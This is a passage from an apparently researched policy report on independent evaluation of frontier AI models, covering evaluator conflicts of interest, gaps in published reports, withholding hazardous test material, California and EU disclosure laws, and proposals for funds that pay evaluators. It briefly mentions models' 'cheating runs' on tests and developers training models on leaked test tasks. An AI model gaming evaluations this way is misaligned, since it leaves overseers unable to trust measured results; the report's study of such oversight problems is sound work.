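SecureBio's practice gives readers a good basis for deciding how far to trust a result, but little data for recalculating it. It reports overall summary statistics so that developers can't identify particular tasks and train their models to do better on them. For the same reason, it withholds the solutions from companies and keeps a separate set of tasks that it shares with nobody. If a model does worse on the secret set than on the rest, the other tasks may have leaked. These precautions seem prudent after the trouble over FrontierMath. Still, SecureBio could add the number of refusals, honest failures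 and cheating runs to its summary statistics, since developers can't use those totals to learn about any single task.

Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1's rules on conflicts of interest have large gaps. He says its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. Evaluators must disclose any partial ownership by a competitor of the developer, but the standard does not expressly forbid that competitor from controlling them. An evaluator's donors can also hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He illustrates these gaps with a hypothetical founder who gives his shares in an AI company to his sister and leaves the company. The founder then sets up an evaluator with money from their father's charity, and his sister offers him a well-paid job while he is assessing her company.

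The story is a caricature, but the worry behind it is plausible. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) describes people moving between AI companies, evaluators and the charities that fund them. One of his examples is the head of Guidelight, who used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Former employees often know best where to look for a problem, so barring them all would make evaluations worse. Disclosing past jobs and job offers would be a very small burden on evaluators.

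The AI Evaluator Forum has since asked for more in embedded evaluations. Its open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which has more than 100 signatories, calls for openness about methods, findings, the nature of the access and "the broader terms of the evaluation". It says companies should actively help evaluators to be open. It also says evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the company they assess. Anthropic's choice of Faculty is hard to reconcile with this condition, because Faculty's owner, Accenture, has a deal to promote Anthropic's tools.

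### The claim a test supports and the reason for ordering it

Most of the six standards call for an explanation of what a test is supposed to show about the model. A report can include a very precise explanation of this and still omit why the sponsor wanted the test.

Suppose a developer commissions a test of whether its new model gives more help with dangerous biology than its last one. The evaluator runs both under equal conditions and finds no difference. Under OpenAI's playbook, the evaluator would label this a controlled comparison and describe the harness and budget, and could do all of that correctly in the report.

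If the developer ordered the test to decide whether last year's safeguards are still enough, comparing the new model with the old one makes sense, provided those safeguards were adequate for the old model. If it wanted to decide whether to publish the new model's weights, the comparison is the wrong test, because anyone who downloads the weights can retrain the model to be more dangerous than it was when tested. The claim is the same in both cases and may well be true, so readers can spot the mismatch only if they know which decision the test was meant to inform.

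ISO 14044 requires life cycle assessors to state the reasons for a study, its intended use and its audience. None of the AI standards clearly requires the same of a sponsor, although two come fairly close. Under the Canadian guidance, evaluators should specify why an evaluation was developed, but the guidance explains this mostly in terms of the ability or risk being tested and the kind of user the result applies to, such as an ordinary customer or a criminal. Audit Cards have a "goal" entry, but it refers to the context of use.

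The international network tells evaluators to decide why they are doing an evaluation before they start, and to refer to this in their reports. It adds that an evaluator working for a private firm should consider the firm's business objectives. In its example, the right way to score software that screens job applicants depends on the client's aims. A firm that fears missing good candidates should choose a measure that penalises wrongful rejections, while a firm with too many applicants should choose one that penalises wrongful acceptances. But the network doesn't say that the report should disclose the client's aims.

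All of this advice is for evaluators, who know only as much about the sponsor's reasons as the sponsor has told them. The sponsor would have to state those reasons itself. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) already gives the industry three terms for an assessment's purpose: confirmation, robustness and supplementation. A sponsor could easily say which it had in mind, but almost any test fits at least one, and none refers to a release date or a customer.

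France's national institute for AI evaluation has a better formula. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the institute advises evaluators who are short of time and money to first be clear about which decision the work will inform, for whom, and what results would change the next step. A sponsor could publish its answers in three sentences. The third would probably be the most valuable, because a developer that has said which score would delay a release can't quietly decide afterwards that the score was unimportant.

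The timing of the statement matters too. *PREP-Eval v1.0*, a protocol for evaluating AI systems, includes preregistration partly so that readers can see whether anyone revised the goals because of the analysis. Without a dated statement, a sponsor that ordered a test to decide on a release could describe it as exploratory research after seeing a result it disliked.

### What reports have contained in practice

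Staufer and her colleagues examined 20 evaluation reports on leading AI models, published between 2023 and 2025 by developers and outside evaluators. They scored each report against their template, giving every component 2 for comprehensive reporting, 1 for minimal reporting or 0 for none. The total scores are as follows.

| Component | Comprehensive | Minimal | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justifications | 4 | 14 | 2 |
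| Assumptions | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| Limitations | 8 | 10 | 2 |
| Who the evaluators were | 3 | 9 | 8 |
| What they tested | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| How they tested it | 3 | 17 | 0 |
| Access and resources | 0 | 7 | 13 |
| Selection and pay of evaluators | 0 | 3 | 17 |
| Review and communication | 4 | 14 | 2 |

Every report described, at least partly, what the evaluators tested and how. Only three disclosed anything about how the developer had chosen the evaluators or who had paid them, and all three were developers' own papers, one from Cohere and two from Google. The seven reports from METR, AISI and Apollo Research all scored zero on this point. METR takes no payment from AI companies, and AISI is a government body, so stating this in a sentence or two would presumably have raised their scores.

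The neglect may have started with researchers. Of the 25 earlier papers that Staufer and colleagues used to build the template, 23 made reporting assumptions a central argument, but only 11 discussed the selection and pay of evaluators at all. Even the common advice to report assumptions had a limited effect, since no report covered its assumptions comprehensively.

These figures describe reporting before the template existed, so they don't show that anyone broke a rule. They measure how much a report discloses rather than how good the evaluation was, and the people who scored the reports had also designed the template. Some of the 20 were general papers introducing a model, such as the one for DeepSeek-R1, and may not have been intended as safety reports. But four Google documents published between June and December 2024 had average scores between 0.56 and 1.44. Google was evidently able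 to write more complete reports, which suggests that habit explains much of the difference.

McCaslin and colleagues designed STREAM's checklist to double as a rubric that third parties can use to score a developer's model report item by item. Their paper includes a stylised example of a graded report. They stress that a good grade would show only that the developer had reported the evaluation clearly, so a report on a badly designed test can still score well.

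Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) made a much larger count, covering AI benchmarks in general. For *Evaluation Cards*, they built a tool that gathers published scores from several databases, and applied it to about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. At least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring method. Where developers and outsiders had both reported on the same thing, outsiders' reports contained 16.6% of the basic settings and developers' reports contained none.

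Reuel and her colleagues also found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. When several organisations had measured the same pair, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in about half of cases. Most of these benchmarks are unrelated to safety. The true gaps in reporting could also be somewhat smaller, because a tool that works from databases may overlook a setting that a developer mentioned in an appendix.

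They doubt that new forms will help much, because evaluators have seldom adopted forms that repeat work already done for a system card. Their tool instead fills in as much as it can from existing sources. That is a sensible way to collect temperatures and token limits, but it can't collect a sponsor's reasons or the fee, because it can gather only published information.

### Withholding details for security

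Evaluators withhold some information for good reasons. To test whether a model can help with a biological weapon, they may need questions and answers that would help someone build one. Criminals could use a full account of how testers got around a model's safeguards to do the same. ISED recommends that evaluators keep such material from the public and instead describe how they made and checked the test, perhaps with a few synthetic examples.

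The other reason is contamination, the leak of test questions into the training data of later models. Publishing only a sample doesn't fully solve this, because a developer can use the sample to generate similar questions and train on those. ISED concludes that evaluators have to withhold a large proportion of a test to reduce the risk substantially, and reports that evaluators still disagree about how large.

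These arguments apply to tasks, transcripts and methods of attack, but not to the budget, the threshold, the number of refusals or the evaluator's fee. Disclosing who paid for a test wouldn't help anyone build a weapon, yet 17 of the 20 reports left it out. Secrecy can also let errors go undetected, as it did for a long time with FrontierMath.

Evaluators have several ways to protect hazardous material without hiding everything, and some of them leave much more room for a rerun than others.

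| What the evaluator releases | Recalculation | Repetition with changed settings |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome counts and scoring rule, with the tasks secret | Yes, under any rule that uses those counts | No |
| A description of the test and some synthetic examples | No | Only with substitute tasks |
| A third party's statement about the secret details | Only by the third party, if it has the run records | Only by the third party, if it also has the model |
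| Tasks and run records, to vetted researchers | Yes | Yes, if they also have the model |
| Run records, to a custodian who can open them later | Yes, but late | No |
| A list of what the evaluator withheld | No | No |

For sensitive details, STREAM relies on a third party's statement. The developer leaves these details out of its report, gives them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and publishes that body's statement. This is a reasonable protection against a developer that falsely claims to have good evidence. However, readers get the body's opinion without the facts behind it, which Buck of Redwood Research called evidence-laundering, and they must trust that the body would object if necessary.

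*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* mentions escrow as a term that a developer and an evaluator could agree on. Under escrow, a custodian keeps the evaluators' notes and other sensitive material. The paper also warns that a developer with too much control over those records could undermine the evaluator's independence. Escrow would at least stop the records from disappearing when the developer withdraws the model. But if the custodian opened them only years later, outsiders could correct the score too late to change the decision that relied on it.

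Evaluators sometimes need to hide their tasks from the developer too. MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes attempts to run a test without letting the developer see the prompts. Google DeepMind staff wrote that the prompts were hidden in this way in a recent collaboration, and they expect this to matter most for cybersecurity and for tests by governments. The collaboration published its method but no score for the Google model involved, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. An earlier demonstration with Anthropic and AISI used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, in place of a current one, and five rows of a dataset in place of a confidential test. If the technique works at full scale, a second evaluator could repeat a secret test on a company's model without revealing the test, though the company would still have to allow it.

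Giving access to vetted researchers allows more rerunning than other forms of release. ISED already distinguishes what evaluators should tell the public from what they can share with trusted bodies, such as governments and oversight organisations, and a university laboratory with suitable security could count as a trusted body. The developer is a poor choice to decide who qualifies because it could exclude its critics. A government institute that depends on the developer's cooperation is probably better, though not ideal. The researchers would also need the right to publish a different score and the counting rule behind it. Otherwise they would be no better placed than someone who reads a life cycle assessment under a nondisclosure agreement.

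A list of withheld items takes almost no effort to produce and makes the other options easier to ask for, although it doesn't allow anyone to rerun the evaluation. A vetted researcher can see exactly what to request from an entry such as "transcripts of 18 refused attempts, withheld because they contain hazardous instructions", and everyone else can judge whether the reason is plausible.

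## Laws on disclosure and proposals to change who pays

A developer that dislikes a voluntary reporting standard can ignore it or hire an evaluator that ignores it. Lawmakers have begun to require some disclosure, and California has started to regulate outside organisations that check AI companies' work. California's laws still don't give the public the sponsor's reasons for an evaluation, the evaluator's contract, or enough data to compute a different score. Some critics think even a law that did all of this would achieve little as long as companies choose and pay their own evaluators.

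### What developers and auditors must disclose

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The text of the act, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), requires such a developer to publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent of third-party evaluators' involvement when it releases a new model. The developer can include these summaries in the system card.

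For the invented hacking test described earlier, a system card would probably satisfy these provisions if it reported "30%, below our threshold" and mentioned that an outside evaluator had run the test. The Act doesn't require disclosure of the outcome counts or the counting rule, so an outsider could not recalculate the score.

SB 53 does more about thresholds for dangerous capabilities, requiring large developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they define and assess them. However, a developer could perhaps comply by describing its approach without giving a number.

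The Act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. "Misleading" could cover an accurate but selective report. But the ban exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer could defend most of the counting rules in the invented example on those grounds.

The public learns less about models that a company uses internally. The developer sends summaries of its risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, by default every three months, but the summaries are exempt from public records requests. The public would therefore learn nothing from them about a model like the unreleased one behind most of the attack on Hugging Face.

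*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which SB 53 cites, recommended both whistleblower protection and a safe harbour for third-party evaluators. SB 53 adopted only the whistleblower protection. It covers employees who report a serious danger to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company. It does not cover an employee who takes the same concern to an outside evaluator such as METR.

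California added two laws on 9 September 2026, which Governor Gavin Newsom approved while federal legislation remained stalled (MLex, 2026). One of them, SB 813, lets a state agency designate "independent verification organisations", outside bodies with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria. Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), developers do not have to hire these organisations. A developer that does may pay market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result.

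According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early version of the bill would have required courts hearing lawsuits over harm from a certified model to presume that the developer had taken reasonable care, unless the plaintiff showed otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case. Because a favourable report now helps developers less in court, they have less incentive to seek an assessment, but also less incentive to look for a lenient assessor.

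The other law, AB 1405, covers audits of the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law. From 1 January 2029, auditors must register with the state before carrying out such an audit. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) requires them to report the audit's scope and objectives, its results, the documents supporting those results, and any gaps in the auditor's access. They must keep this material for at least ten years. It is close to what an outsider would need to check their work, but the company they audited is the only party they have to give it to.

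| | SB 53 | SB 813 | AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who discloses | Large developers | Designated verifiers | Registered auditors |
| Who receives it | The public, or a state office for internal use | A state agency and the Legislature | The audited company |
| Sponsor's goal | No | No | The audit's objectives |
| Evaluator's terms | Only how far outsiders took part | Changes in funding that affect independence | No |
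| Data for a rerun | Summaries of results | Summaries of methods | Documents supporting the results |

AB 1405 probably doesn't cover a capability test that a developer orders voluntarily, such as the invented one. Lawmakers also weakened its employment rules. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it, while the final law only bars them from seeking or accepting one during the audit.

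Registration could be expensive for small evaluators. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) reported the state agency's estimate that an earlier version of the scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If 50 auditors registered and their fees covered the lower figure, each would pay $100,000 a year. A large accounting firm could afford that more easily than a nonprofit with a dozen staff.

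Illinois has gone further than California by requiring audits. Kalkar and colleagues report that its SB 315, enacted in July 2026, requires large developers to have their catastrophic risk assessments audited every year from 2028. The auditors must be competent and financially independent of the developers. In their summary of the law, Kalkar and colleagues mention no duty to publish the sponsor's goal, the auditor's terms or the underlying records.

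The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary tool that helps developers comply with the binding AI Act. The code sets out when a developer needs an independent assessment, as Koivula and Tlaie (2025) note in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*. Under Appendix 3.5, signatories commit to using qualified outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have searched and found nobody suitable. Signatories send their detailed reports to the European Commission's AI Office, and the public gets a summary at most. The Commission may therefore be able to question methodological choices that outside researchers never hear about.

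The United States has no comparable federal law. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, would require the largest developers to have organisations licensed by the Department of Commerce assess them every six months. In September the Trump administration and leading AI companies instead agreed on a voluntary accord, which Kalkar and her colleagues describe as an endorsement of self-regulation.

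### A rule that gives rivals the data

An American financial disclosure rule goes further than any of these. It covers credit ratings, which estimate how likely a borrower is to repay investors. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that packaged loans into securities paid rating agencies to rate them, an arrangement called "issuer-pays". Kalkar and colleagues recount that a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Agencies gave top ratings to securities backed by risky mortgages, and investors relied on these ratings until the housing market collapsed.

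Rule 17g-5 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) left the issuer-pays arrangement in place but gave other rating agencies access to the data that the bank gives the agency it hires. They can use this data to publish unsolicited ratings, so the hired agency has to consider that a competitor with the same information might contradict it.

Under an equivalent rule for AI, a developer that gave one evaluator its test results or run records would have to offer them to other qualified evaluators. Those evaluators could then recalculate the score without asking the developer's permission, but they would also need the model to repeat the test with a larger budget or a different harness.

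The rule gives a second agency the data it needs to produce an unsolicited rating, but no fee for producing one. An agency that hopes for business from the same bank also has a reason not to publish a harsh one.

AI evaluation may have an advantage here, because donors already support organisations such as METR whose purpose is to examine AI companies' claims. But such work can be slow for unpaid volunteers, as it was in the reanalysis of Study 329. The much larger recalculation of electricity studies had government funding.

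Developers could reasonably object to an AI version of Rule 17g-5 because some run records contain hazardous instructions, and each additional recipient makes a leak more likely. A company that had to share everything with every qualified evaluator might also give its chosen evaluator less. The rule would therefore work best if it allowed wide sharing of outcome counts and scoring rules, which are safe to share, and set stricter conditions for full transcripts.

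### Publishing the terms of an audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* argues that the public can't judge the safety of advanced AI from published information alone, because companies have good reasons to keep many details confidential and experts have to interpret the rest. It proposes that independent auditors examine the confidential material and publish conclusions that others can rely on.

If readers can't see the evidence, they need to know how far to trust the auditor. The paper therefore calls for compulsory disclosure of financial relationships and standard terms of engagement. Standard terms would prevent a company from choosing the auditor that asks for the least access or gives it the most control over publication. The paper also recommends waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors.

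The paper proposes four "assurance levels" to show readers how much an audit can establish. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them at the lower levels, but could rule out significant deception by it at the highest. The paper places the best current practice at the first level and describes the top two as not yet feasible. Stating the assurance level would be useful in reports such as METR's on the Hugging Face attack, where the investigators initially depended on transcripts that OpenAI had selected.

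Publishing terms takes little effort, since the contract already exists. It would have revealed OpenAI's approval clause without anyone having to wait for the company to release excerpts. But a company can publish a restrictive contract and keep using it, particularly if its competitors' contracts are just as restrictive. Standard terms would do more to change behaviour, although a company may then refuse an unusually sensitive investigation that it would have allowed on special terms. Many of the paper's contributors work for evaluators, which would gain business if audits became compulsory, but the paper also says that the field should urgently explore ways to make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

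### Paying evaluators from a common fund

In July 2025, Koivula and Tlaie proposed that each leading AI company contribute a share of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, for example 0.05%, to a common fund. They estimated that each company would contribute between $10 million and $50 million, based on annual spending of $19 billion to $100 billion. The fund, rather than the companies, would choose and pay the assessors.

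These sums are large for the field. At the top of the range, a single company's contribution would equal about 70% of the $71 million in commitments that METR raised in six months. The company would pay about as much as a large American corporation pays for an ordinary financial audit.

Under one proposal, the Frontier Model Forum could provide the first money for a shared fund and bring the founding members together. An independent nonprofit would then run the fund, partly to address competition law concerns about rival companies pooling their resources. The fund would rotate assessors so that none worked with one company for too long, and would give them a protected way to report interference.

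The weakness of this plan is that companies could decline to join or stop paying. An industry body would also help set up the institution that is supposed to be independent of industry. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, shows how independent a voluntary arrangement can be. Meta put an initial $130 million into an irrevocable trust, and the trust, not Meta, holds the contracts with board members. Kalkar and colleagues point out that the board still needs more money from Meta to continue.

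Their own proposal, published in November 2026, would make contributions compulsory by law. Companies would pay an evaluation fee in advance, with larger fees for more complex work. A separate fund administrator would collect the money and assign the evaluators, and neither companies nor evaluators would help govern it.

An evaluator would bid for work by submitting a plan that stated the question, the version of the system, the methods and the evidence it needed. The administrator would reject technically inadequate bids before comparing prices. A company could object that an evaluator had a conflict of interest or lacked the right skills, but could not choose a replacement. The evaluator would record the plan before testing and justify any later change. It would receive payment as it completed agreed stages of the work, with no bonus for a favourable result or for finding more failures.

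This arrangement would deal with several problems from the earlier cases. A company could not pick an evaluator whose methods tend to give low scores. The recorded plan would show whether anyone had changed the question after seeing the results. If a company withheld necessary information, the evaluator could report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so the company could not pass by refusing access. If the two sides disagreed about access, they could go to an arbitrator, whose decision would be final.

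The proposal would also put part of the fund into a protected reserve for replication and retesting, and neither the companies nor the original evaluators could veto its use. This would solve the problem left by Rule 17g-5, under which a rival has the data but no one to pay for the work. However, only the company and the oversight body would receive the full report. The public would get a structured statement of the evaluation's result and limits, along with anonymous findings combined from many evaluations, so an academic who disagreed with the counting rule would still lack the data to recalculate the result.

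American drug companies have paid fees since 1992 to fund the government's review of their trials, and Kalkar and colleagues cite this as a precedent. It supports the idea that companies can pay for scrutiny without choosing who does it. But drug companies still design and run most of the trials under review, and evidence from medicine shows how much sponsors can influence a trial through its design and conduct. A closer model is the Health Effects Institute, which the motor industry and the US Environmental Protection Agency jointly fund to study air pollution. Its research and review committees work separately from the funders and from each other.

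### Costs of assigning evaluators

Most of the institutions the November proposal needs do not yet exist. Besides the fund administrator, it requires an oversight body, certification bodies for individual evaluators, institutions to validate test methods, and an arbitrator. Kalkar and her colleagues acknowledge this and recommend introducing the requirements in stages.

Speed could be a serious problem. Koivula and Tlaie report that leading companies release a new model about every two months. A process with competitive bids, access disputes, a right of reply and retesting could easily take longer, so the result would describe a model that the company had already replaced. The administrator could save time by assigning evaluators to a company a year in advance. But a long assignment lets the evaluator and the company get comfortable with each other, which is why Koivula and Tlaie want rotation.

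The supply of evaluators would also limit how much difference an independent administrator could make. Kalkar and colleagues describe the pool as small and overlapping heavily with AI companies' own staff and current evaluators. If only three organisations can test for a particular biological danger, the administrator will choose among the same three the company would have considered. All three may hope to work with the company again on other projects, or their staff may hope to work for it.

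A central fund would also have considerable power over which questions evaluators ask. Kalkar and her colleagues think that current proposals focus too much on catastrophic risks and want evaluators to look more at everyday uses, such as AI tutors in schools. Many of the evaluators in this report would set different priorities. Under the proposal, lawmakers would decide which risks need evaluation, which is more democratic than leaving the decision to developers. But if lawmakers overlooked a danger, the fund might not pay anyone to look for it, so independent donors would still be useful.

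Changing who pays still leaves the developer in control of the model. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* distinguishes authority over an evaluation's design from authority over the computing, data, funding and model access it requires. In 12 African evaluation projects, evaluators who controlled the design but not these resources never achieved more than partial independence.

In a joint international exercise in 2025, researchers from Kenya's AI safety institute wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and the published record does not show Kenya running any models. The Kenyan researchers shaped what the exercise tested, but they may not have been able to repeat it on their own.

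An evaluator paid from a neutral fund could also get only four days with the model and no helpful-only version, even if it designed an excellent test and had enough money for a large token budget. Payment reform therefore needs to include legal rights to access models and publish results. The November proposal includes access rights that an arbitrator could enforce, but public reporting is one of its weaker parts.

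### Evaluations without consequences

*How the flagship project of the AI Safety Community ended up helping AI Corporations*, a LessWrong essay by an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI, argues that evaluations make sense only where the law requires a company to act on a worrying result. Apollo Research's own account of how its work would reduce risk assumes regulations that require both outside audits and action on concerning findings. The essay argues that no such regulations exist, and its author knew of no case in which an external evaluation had forced a company to block or delay a model.

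The essay also objects that evaluations put the burden of proof on the wrong side. Since experts have warned that AI could cause human extinction, the author thinks companies should have to show that their research is safe before continuing. Evaluators who look for dangerous capabilities instead assume that the company may proceed unless someone finds a problem. Meanwhile, a respected evaluator's involvement may reassure the public and improve the company's image.

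One commenter objected that regulations do exist, including SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act, and believed that evaluators had helped to get them passed. Another argued that a law restricting dangerous models would need people who could test for danger, and would be easier to pass if those people were already at work. The first commenter compared this with American drug regulation. In 1962, after a public outcry, Congress made manufacturers prove that their drugs were safe and effective, but it could build on an agency and laws from earlier generations.

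The replies make a good case for developing evaluations before the law requires them, but they don't show that current results do much to constrain developers. For example, better disclosure about gpt-oss would have allowed more people to criticise OpenAI's decision to publish the weights, but it wouldn't have given any of them the power to delay publication.

SB 53 attaches one legal consequence to evaluation results. A large developer must comply with the safety framework it publishes, and the state's Attorney General can seek a civil penalty if it doesn't. If the framework promises stronger safeguards for models that score above a certain level, a developer that releases such a model without them may be breaking the law. An outsider who showed that a result of 30% should have been 43% could therefore ask the Attorney General to investigate.

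But the developer writes the framework and can choose a high threshold or describe its commitments vaguely. It can also change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The outsider would still need the four outcome counts to show that the score should have been higher, and SB 53 does not require the developer to publish them.
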